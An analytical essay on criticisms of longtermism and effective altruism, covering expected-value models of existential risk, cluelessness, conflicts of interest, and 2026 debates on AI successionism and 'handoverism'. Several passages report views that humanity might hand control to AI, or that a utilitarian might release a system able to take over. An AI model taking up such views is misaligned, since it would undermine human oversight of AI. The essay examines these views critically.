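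This is Beckstead's deathbed paradox with much worse odds, and someone who thought this way might gamble with other people's deposits. MacAskill argued in 2024 that the fraud probably didn't come from such a calculation, citing research that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits carefully. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for a duty to help the far future also applies only where no serious moral constraint stands in the way, which rules out theft. A donor who accepts Risk Neutrality without any such constraint has no comparable rule against stealing.

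## Can anyone predictably improve the far future?

Even if the FTX Future Fund had paid out all the money it promised, nobody could have checked whether its grants improved the far future. Some critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the far future matters enormously, but doubt that anyone alive today can predictably improve it.

### Effects that later events undo

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that experts' political and economic forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and that nobody has a proper record of forecasts made more than a century ahead. He asks how quickly the effects of a good deed would have to fade before a donor should ignore the far future.

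A donor might help humanity survive the next thousand years, but a later catastrophe could still kill everyone. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either event, the donor's help no longer makes a difference. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000.

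He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within a thousand years. Tarsney assumes, very cautiously, that if everyone worked on nothing else for all that time, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The money buys 20,000 hours of work out of a total of 10¹⁶, so it raises the chance by

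0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or two in 100 trillion.

If humanity stays on Earth, with people living six billion healthy years every year, the gain lasts for 1/r years on average and is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r healthy years.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 80 million years. Such a low rate seems unlikely for a civilisation on one planet. But if people start settling other stars in a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light and average 300 million per star, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The break-even rate then rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. The table shows the value of the survival grant as a multiple of the public health grant.

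| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The results for Earth look bad for longtermism, but they depend heavily on the figure of two in 100 trillion for what $1 million can achieve. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that $1 million cuts the risk by one in 100 million, 500,000 times as much. If that gain lasted until Tarsney's far future begins, the grant would do more good than public health spending, even with a cancelling event every 170 years. The disagreement is therefore more about what money can achieve now than about how long the effects last.

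Tarsney also suspects that improvements in values and institutions are easier to undo than survival, and more likely to happen later anyway. This counts against MacAskill's case for working on Flourishing. MacAskill and Assadi's reply depends on a claim about AI. They argue that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, which would make r tiny for whatever the constitution protects.

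### Not knowing the rate

Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities helps the longtermist, because a tenfold fall in r can make the grant up to ten thousand times as valuable. Suppose that someone gives a chance of only one in 1,000 to space settlement and, if it happens, one in 1,000 to a rate of one in a million per year. Those two possibilities alone make the survival grant worth

0.001 × 0.001 × 47 million = 47

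times as much as the public health grant. If the same person gives a further one-in-a-million chance to Bostrom's simulated minds, the multiple rises to about 160 billion.

The higher figure relies on a one-in-a-million scenario, on top of two other unlikely assumptions and a grant that almost certainly makes no difference. One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of simulated minds on that scale might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case they would add nothing. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits he can't prove it. He concludes that longtermism survives his challenge if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views it survives only through fanaticism. This is much less of a worry for a donor who thinks $1 million can cut the risk by one in ten million and that space settlement and a low r are both likely.

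### Why a high risk can weaken the case

People who work on existential risk often argue that their work is urgent because the risk is high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that a high risk makes it harder to claim that this work has astronomical value. He developed the argument further in *High risk, low reward*.

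Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if r is 0.1%.

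Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. Getting through this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The cut raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so it gains

f × r × v ÷ r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, r. If r is 20% per century and f, the fraction of this century's risk removed, is 50%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 × 5, or half a century. Halving a risk of 2% gains 0.01 × 50, also half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century, because the survivors face the same danger in the next.

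In Beckstead's worked example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million was worth an expected 10,000 years of civilisation. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, civilisation can expect to last about 500 years, and the same cut is worth 0.000001 × 500 years, or about four hours. The estimates differ because Beckstead allowed for a small chance that civilisation lasts 100 trillion years, which is practically impossible at 20% risk per century. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, humanity needs an average risk of about one in 14 million per century. According to a forum summary of Thorstad's later paper, he thinks leading models leave out morally relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

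Half a century of life for the whole world is still an enormous benefit. Suppose that AI accounts for half of the total risk and that, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. Then f is 0.5%, and if a century contains ten billion lives, the gain is equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $20 each. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with mosquito nets costs $4,000. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk might be worth doing for the sake of people alive today alone, and denies only that its value is astronomical.

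He also tests more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, halving this century's 20% risk gains 2.5 centuries at today's value. If value grows with the square of that number, it gains 22.5. With no growth, halving the risk in every future century gains five. None of these gains is astronomical, but with a risk of 0.2% per century, the two growth assumptions give 250 and about 250,000 centuries. The gains are therefore very large only when the risk is small.

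### The time of perils

A high risk now can support the astronomical case if the risk soon becomes very low and stays there. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the gains, in centuries, from halving the risk for the first century only, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
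|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 135 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should do almost anything to reach Monday. If the danger lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser as well as more powerful. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the likely improvements are too small. For example, a united world would care about everyone's safety, while each country now cares mainly about its own people's. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people whose safety they consider by less than seven. He also doubts that voters would accept governments much more patient than the voters themselves.

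Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also describes what an ideal planner would spend, while real countries prefer to leave global safety to each other.

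Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile AI could follow them. Colonies many light years apart would have more warning, but people won't build those for a very long time.

The argument most relevant to AI is Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that advanced AI could end the peril by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this but sets it aside as too large a question for one paper. If Bostrom is right, the perilous period might last only until AI arrives. Halving a 20% risk would then gain 100 centuries if the later risk were 0.1%, and 1,000 if it were 0.01%. An AI system could watch every laboratory in the world without tiring, and copies of it could continue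 for millennia.

But an authority that strong might also be a tyranny nobody could remove, which would keep people alive without giving them a good future. If several rival powers had advanced AI, they might invent weapons faster than defences. Making the world much safer than it is now would not be enough, because even a 1% risk per century leaves an expected future of only about 10,000 years. No one has seen a society run by advanced AI, so there is no evidence about how stable one would be.

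These objections show that nobody has established the time of perils. They don't show that it is very unlikely, and Thorstad's conclusion needs it to be. Suppose that someone gives only a 10% chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, and otherwise expects the danger to stay at 20%. Halving this century's risk is then worth

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 8.45 centuries,

or 17 times as much as in Thorstad's simple model. A 1% chance that the later risk is one in a million per century would add another 800. A chance of 1% is small, but people routinely insure their houses against less likely events.

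### Cluelessness

Tarsney and Thorstad both focus on how long a benefit lasts. An act with good immediate effects might also do more harm than good over the centuries, and it may be impossible to tell whether it will. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so different children are born. Everything they and their descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady, and one of them might become a murderous dictator.

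Each generation passes these effects on to more people, so they don't fade over time. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If a million independent effects each add or subtract one unit of good, the total will typically be about 800 units from zero.

Greaves thinks cases like this pose no problem for someone who acts on expected value. There is exactly as much reason to think that refusing to help the old lady will produce the dictator as that helping her will, so the two possibilities are equally probable and cancel out. The philosopher James Lenman had objected that treating possibilities as equally likely for lack of evidence leads to contradictions. A person who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of one half if the options are "red" and "not red", or one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves agrees that the principle needs limits, but points out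 that even the statistics of medical trials depend on some version of it.

She is more worried about cases where there are serious reasons on both sides. Charity evaluators rate mosquito nets by how many young children they save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and unlike the imaginary dictators, they don't come in matching pairs.

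Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that the indirect effects of saving a life could be worth anything from −3 to +5 lives on average, depending on which probabilities in the range one uses. Adding the life itself gives a total between −2 and +6. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities in the range, so the donor may either give or not give. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any of them, so both giving and not giving are wrong, and neither rule helps the donor choose between them.

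A sceptic can reply that people should act on their best guess, and Greaves allows that this may be right. This approach lets donors make decisions, but two sensible people could make opposite guesses and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Longtermists can also reply that cluelessness is a reason to choose projects for their long-run effects, instead of for other reasons in the hope that those effects are good. This reply works fairly well for tracking asteroids but less well for AI. Karnofsky once feared that the Singularity Institute would increase the danger from AI, and safety research may encourage companies to release more powerful systems. Under the liberal rule, a donor unsure about these effects could fund either AI safety or mosquito nets, so longtermism would no longer put AI first.

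*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If so, the problem applies to everyday decisions too, and critics can't use it against longtermism without also giving up their confidence that helping the old lady is good.

### Invented and measured probabilities

In December 2020, Masrani and his friend Ben Chugg objected to the numbers themselves, Masrani in *A case against strong longtermism* and Chugg in a follow-up. GiveWell bases its estimates for mosquito nets on trials and surveys, whereas the estimates for AI come from intuition. Putting both into the same formula makes them look equally reliable.

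Their main target was a calculation in the 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. If $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and 10¹⁵ people are yet to live, then $10,000 does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. Spent on bed nets, it would save about three. Even if a critic makes the 0.001% a hundred times smaller, spending on AI risk still does more good, equivalent to saving 1,000 lives. If the critic goes lower, a defender can assume a larger future population. Chugg complained that no evidence could count against a result protected in this way.

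Masrani also argued that the expected value of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and the share of good ones depends on the order in which someone counts them. This is a mistake, because probabilities don't have to come from counting. A forecaster could give the first future on an endless list a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and the total would be 1. Forecasters also don't need such a list to estimate the probability that humanity will survive the century.

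The complaint about intuition is harder to answer. The usual reply is that donors can't avoid guessing. Someone who chooses nets because researchers have measured their benefits is still betting that the unmeasured alternatives do less good. They are also leaving out the effects on population and politics that worried Greaves, which amounts to guessing that those effects add up to roughly nothing. Calling a project "too speculative" also implies a probability, but leaves it unstated, which makes it harder for other people to dispute.

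This reply shows that donors need some estimate, but not that they should trust a guess as much as a measurement. Karnofsky's method of adjusting unreliable estimates towards the value of a typical charity is one way to trust guesses less. Track records can also help, because if a forecaster has given many events a 10% chance, anyone can check whether about a tenth of them happened. No one can run that check on a chance of two in 100 trillion. The objection therefore weakens calculations that multiply a minute chance by an astronomically large future much more than it weakens a claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, though that claim is also about a single unprecedented event.

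Chugg also worried that people can't improve effects a thousand years away in the way they usually make progress, by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. AI safety researchers do get some feedback of this kind. They can test whether a training method stops a model from cheating, and drop the method if it fails.

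## Does concern for the far future put people alive today at risk?

If nobody can predictably improve the far future, the money and careers spent on trying are wasted. Some critics go further and argue that the attempt harms or neglects people alive today. Some of their criticisms are of the argument for focusing on the far future, which could be dangerous even if everyone who used it were honest and kind. Others are of the wealth, conduct and friendships of the people who use it, and would not show that the argument is unsound.

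### Harm now for lives later

Émile Torres worked on existential risk before turning against the field. In essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021, Torres argued that longtermism is dangerous because it makes almost any present suffering look small beside the number of people who might live later. One of Torres's examples was a 2002 paper in which Bostrom called the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

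Bostrom's later arithmetic shows how concern for the far future could be used to excuse killing people today. He valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives. By that measure, an act that achieved this cut but killed ten million people would be a net gain of 90 million lives, though Bostrom didn't recommend any such act.

Longtermists usually reply that some acts are wrong however good the results, and that nobody should be certain enough of one moral theory to kill for it. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), accepts that they often stress this uncertainty and that some actively oppose extreme measures, but she finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their reasoning. She has a point, because someone who gives total utilitarianism only a 1% chance of being right, and multiplies by that chance, still counts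 the killing as a gain of 900,000 lives. Whether anything outweighs that gain depends on how wrong the killing is under the other theories. A parliament of moral theories, like the one Bostrom suggested, gives better protection, and so does a rule that no stakes can override. The duty to help the far future that Greaves and MacAskill defend does not require breaking serious moral constraints, though they let high stakes override lesser ones.

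The projects longtermists fund are much less alarming. Olvera lists effective altruist projects such as testing sewage for new diseases and developing ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, which would protect people now as well as later. These projects are only modest evidence that longtermism is safe for people alive today, because a dangerous principle might cause harm only in a rare emergency, and the movement's most famous donor defrauded his customers while promising to give his fortune away.

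Neglect is a more likely danger than atrocity. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, criticised the attention and money going to long-term AI scenarios in a 2025 position paper, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to research on aligning AI with human aims. At $5,000 a life, mosquito nets bought with that money would have saved about 67,000 people. But an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today. Research that reduced the chance of everyone's death by more than

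67,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 120,000

would have saved more of them, in expectation, than the nets. Nobody can measure whether the research did that. The disagreement is about AI, though, and a critic could win it without saying anything about future generations.

### Wealthy donors and present injustice

Crary also argues that longtermism attracts rich donors because it does not challenge the sources of their wealth. She notes that MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised, and roughly $7 million more to programmes at these and other organisations with ties to him. This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does little to show that the argument for longtermism is wrong, since rich donors can also favour views that are true.

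Crary's more philosophical objection is to the method. Effective altruists compare interventions by how much wellbeing each produces, from a standpoint meant to be impartial. Crary thinks this method can't explain what is wrong with an injustice such as racism, because that requires knowing the history of the institutions that keep producing it. In her view, a donor who looks only at measurable results will address the effects of injustice, and may draw money away from the political movements that could remove its cause.

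Some effective altruists have answered that they can evaluate social movements too, and can use the qualitative methods of sociologists. Crary replies that their detached standpoint rules this out. The movement's record suggests otherwise, since its donors have supported campaigns for cage-free eggs, more housing and bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, all of which change laws or the behaviour of companies. But these campaigns work within existing markets and governments, and Crary complains that the movement never looks beyond them. She finds the same limit in Ord and MacAskill's writing on climate change, which discusses clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements but hardly any deeper social change.

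She is also appalled that they ask whether warming would cause extinction or "only" kill billions. This is a fair description of maxipok, which does give a disaster that leaves survivors far lower priority than one that leaves none. 80,000 Hours would say that its own ranking shows where one more person can help most and doesn't imply that the deaths matter less.

Singer proposes helping people out of poverty and into school as a compromise. If this is a pivotal moment in history, he argues, such help is about as likely to improve the future as anything else, and if it isn't, the help will still have been worthwhile. Crary rejects this because she thinks effective altruists misunderstand poverty as well. A longtermist would reject it because, if AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, work on AI is probably a better response than schooling.

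In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) has since applied the criticism of philanthropy to the large AI companies. She warns that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong when they treat the economy as free of ethical questions.

### A small circle with similar views

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that it rested on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and the hope of transforming humanity through technology. Few people hold all of these views, yet they shaped what researchers counted as a catastrophe and which remedies they considered. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from any one vision of the future and to give a much wider range of people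 a say in decisions about risk. They also reported that colleagues had worried the paper would cost them funding.

There is evidence that effective altruism relies on a narrow circle of people. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were about 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. The estimates of AI risk that Aird collected often came from people who had seen each other's estimates. 80,000 Hours takes advice from its largest funder.

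The best reply is that concern about AI extends well beyond this group. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Karnofsky had no such survey in 2012, when he was trying to interpret the experts' silence.

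The survey is evidence against the suspicion that a few friends in Oxford and San Francisco invented the danger. Cremer and Kemp's question about who should decide which futures are acceptable remains open, because AI researchers are also a small group and have no special authority on that.

Some of the narrowness has a practical cause. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, says university computer science isn't set up to support work on that scale. Many researchers, whatever their philosophy, therefore feel they have to join a company to study the most advanced systems.

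### A cosmos of happy machines

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, raised a more specific fear. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies might gamble with human survival for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

The idea follows from the numbers in "Astronomical Waste", which allow for 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time but only 10²³ biological humans. If simulated minds can be happy, and their happiness counts as much as anyone's, nearly all the possible value of the future lies in their lives. Human survival then matters mainly because humans could create these minds.

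Doubts about whether machines can feel anything don't remove the problem for someone who maximises expected value. Give machine happiness a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the simulated minds still count for

10³⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 10²⁹,

a million times more than the biological population. Doubts about whether machines would be happy or miserable help more, because if both are equally likely the expected value falls to zero.

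The usual definition of existential risk offers humans little protection either. Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if machines without experiences replaced people, but his view may allow conscious machines to replace them. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* adds that the astronomical waste argument gives no clear reason to delay AI if the AIs that wiped out humanity would build their own civilisation. Someone who cares only about total value would have to ask whether that civilisation would be good.

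A utilitarian can usually provide for humans while giving up very little. Bostrom has suggested reserving a small part of the future for them, and setting aside one star in a million would give up only a millionth of the total. Hendrycks worries about cases where nobody can guarantee both the humans' share and the rest. For example, the public might vote to keep AI permanently under human control. A utilitarian who believed that the AIs had better values might see the vote as a disastrous lock-in and release a system able to take over.

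Hendrycks gives only weak evidence that people at AI companies would act this way. He cites estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. He also lists ties between effective altruism and Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. But Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

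Commenters in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* found the charge odd, because effective altruists worry about extinction almost obsessively. One pointed out that even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the universe would first have to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned AI might not care about anyone's happiness, including its own. Another complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because it leads to conclusions he dislikes, and that slave-owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

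Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, under which people should care more about those to whom they are more closely connected. This is a reason not to let AIs with little connection to humans replace them. But it could also excuse favouring one's own race or nation, as a commenter objected, though Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. Effective altruism began by rejecting the idea that people should care less about the poor in other countries, so adopting Eigenism would mean giving up much more than longtermism.

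Giving up utilitarianism wouldn't remove the danger. Hendrycks quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton argues from evolution and intelligence, not from the sum of future happiness.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks even this debate is too narrow. Many people who reject replacement by AI still want enhanced "posthumans" to take over from the biological species, and Bostrom wrote in 2013 that such a change might be very good. People who choose to change themselves aren't victims in the way people killed by a machine are, so Torres's objection is strongest when applied to people who would rather not change and might have no place in a posthuman world.

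### Handing over control

Far more people seem willing to give AI control over humanity's future than to accept extinction. After three weeks in San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo reported in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that support for giving AI control, known as "handoverism", was alarmingly common among people working on AI, but that few welcomed extinction. One employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed.

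Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too closely tied to the AI industry and is too willing to let machines take charge of humanity's future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a hostile commentary, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) notes that the listing made many Anthropic employees with ties to the movement very rich.

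Some of the movement's closeness to AI companies is beyond dispute. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the movement's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. People like Carlsmith can reasonably hope to make AI safer from inside the company. But if donors' fortunes depend on Anthropic's shares, the groups they fund have a reason to avoid demanding that the company stop. Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the warnings marketing, but it doesn't show that money has no effect on what people recommend now.

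The evidence about handover is harder to assess. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for handover mainstream in effective altruism and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Hendrycks had quoted Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, as Hendrycks acknowledges.

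In late November, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and Amodei denied wanting such a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation. Two prominent safety researchers, Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, have also rejected handover.

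Zvi Mowshowitz sees a problem even if all the denials are sincere. Every plan he knows of for building superintelligence either hands over control or is at least as bad, so he thinks the only real alternative is not to build it. If he is right, people may support a handover because they think they have no other option. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they are utilitarians.

### The attacks of September 2026

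Politicians joined the argument that autumn. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous".

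Forlini connects the campaign to the administration's resistance to AI regulation. The administration feared that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market, and discrediting effective altruists was a way to discredit worry about AI before it led to new laws. The movement was an easy target because 70% of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. But most Americans share the fear that officials were attacking. In a Politico poll, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

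Other critics disliked the movement's leaders for different reasons. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, dwells on Bankman-Fried's penthouse and on the $18.5 million that Effective Ventures spent on an Oxfordshire manor house for conferences. Donors have good reason to ask about such purchases, but they have no bearing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* is more careful to separate criticism of the movement from the question of AI risk. It calls the popular versions of these philosophies absurd and says it is troubling that so many people who fear AI believe them, but warns readers not to conclude that AI is therefore safe.

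Olvera, a former diplomat and member of the movement, answered that outsiders were judging it by its loudest minority. Only one wing of AI safety thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, and MacAskill was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for that view. Olvera suspects that some people in that wing privately believe the risk is smaller and exaggerate it to make people act. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as cybersecurity and export controls on computer chips.

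This is a fair reply to officials who assume every effective altruist is predicting doom. It doesn't answer Hendrycks or Williams, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still be willing to let AI decide humanity's future. Olvera, like Teslo, was generalising from acquaintances.

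## Does effective altruism's focus on AI risk still depend on the far future?

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) has the latest survey results on what members of the movement think, based on about 1,850 people. Respondents rated each cause area on a five-point scale, from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risk and global health tied for first place, with about 70% rating each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more people gave AI risk the top rating, 35% against 30% for global health. The figure was 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity.

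Global health was clearly the leading cause in 2015. Ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since the survey first included it, and since 2022 only AI risk and animal welfare have gained. Part of the change came from people switching causes. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. People who left the movement because they disliked its new direction were unlikely to take the survey.

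The most committed members lean further towards AI. Asked in 2024 how to divide the movement's resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The overall averages were about 35% and 37%, so somewhat more than half of respondents must have been highly engaged. If only 40% had been, the longtermist share would have fallen to about 33% without anyone changing their mind. The 2024 question also replaced an older score built from ratings of separate causes, and Pedersen and Moss warn against comparing the two.

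Donors' spending differs from what members want. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a comment on Lifland (2022), *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, that the movement still spent more on global health than on AI risk and animal welfare combined. That balance may change, as MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, expected billions of dollars in new donations from people who had grown rich as AI companies rose in value.

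Respondents to the 2024 survey were, on average, neutral on whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with one cluster agreeing and another disagreeing. Agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point since 2022, while ratings of AI risk rose. But people who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher. When a reader asked why the survey treated AI as a longtermist cause, the researchers cited this link and added that people who rate AI highly give almost twice as much to the "longtermist" share. The difference in giving is weak evidence, because the survey labelled that share "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who expects AI to kill them in ten years would naturally put their money there too.

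### Counting only the living

Suppose that advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within the next few decades. Among the eight billion people now alive, that means

0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000 expected deaths,

before counting any future generation. Malaria, at its 2009 rate, would take about 500 years to kill as many.

A donor also needs to know how much of the risk a donation removes. The table shows how the cost of saving one person alive today depends on the size of the risk and the share of it that $1 billion would remove.

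| Risk of extinction | $1 billion removes 1% of it | 0.1% of it | 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1,250,000 |

Counting only people alive today, $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk has to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40,000 to match mosquito nets, which save a life for $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of a 5% risk, or 1/40 of a 0.1% risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, it does better than nets whenever the risk is above 0.25%.

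These thresholds make AI work look somewhat better than it should. Nets mostly save small children, who might have 60 years left to live, while the average person alive has little more than 30. If the catastrophe is decades away, many people now alive will also die of something else first. Correcting for both could make AI work look several times less effective, which matters if its estimated cost per life is near the threshold but hardly at all if it is $125.

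Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made an early attempt at this sum for existential risk in general. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut each year's risk by a hundredth. Extinction would cost people then alive 247 billion years of life, so each year of the project would save

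0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 years,

at about $4,000 each. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs raised the average to $9,200. That compares well with health care in rich countries, but nets cost about $80 per year of life if each child saved lives another 60 years. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was a good buy for someone who ignores future people, though probably not the best.

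A reader replied with a 10% risk from AI within 50 years, and assumed that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of it. This gives $125 per life, or less than $4 per year of life. That is a thousandth of what Lewis's inputs imply, because the reader's yearly risk is 20 times higher and the reader's billion lowers the risk for all 50 years, while Lewis's lowers it for one. The gap does not depend on the moral status of future people. The reader's assumption about duration suits research, because its results last. Lewis's suits work such as monitoring laboratories, which needs funding every year.

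### Leaving out the philosophy

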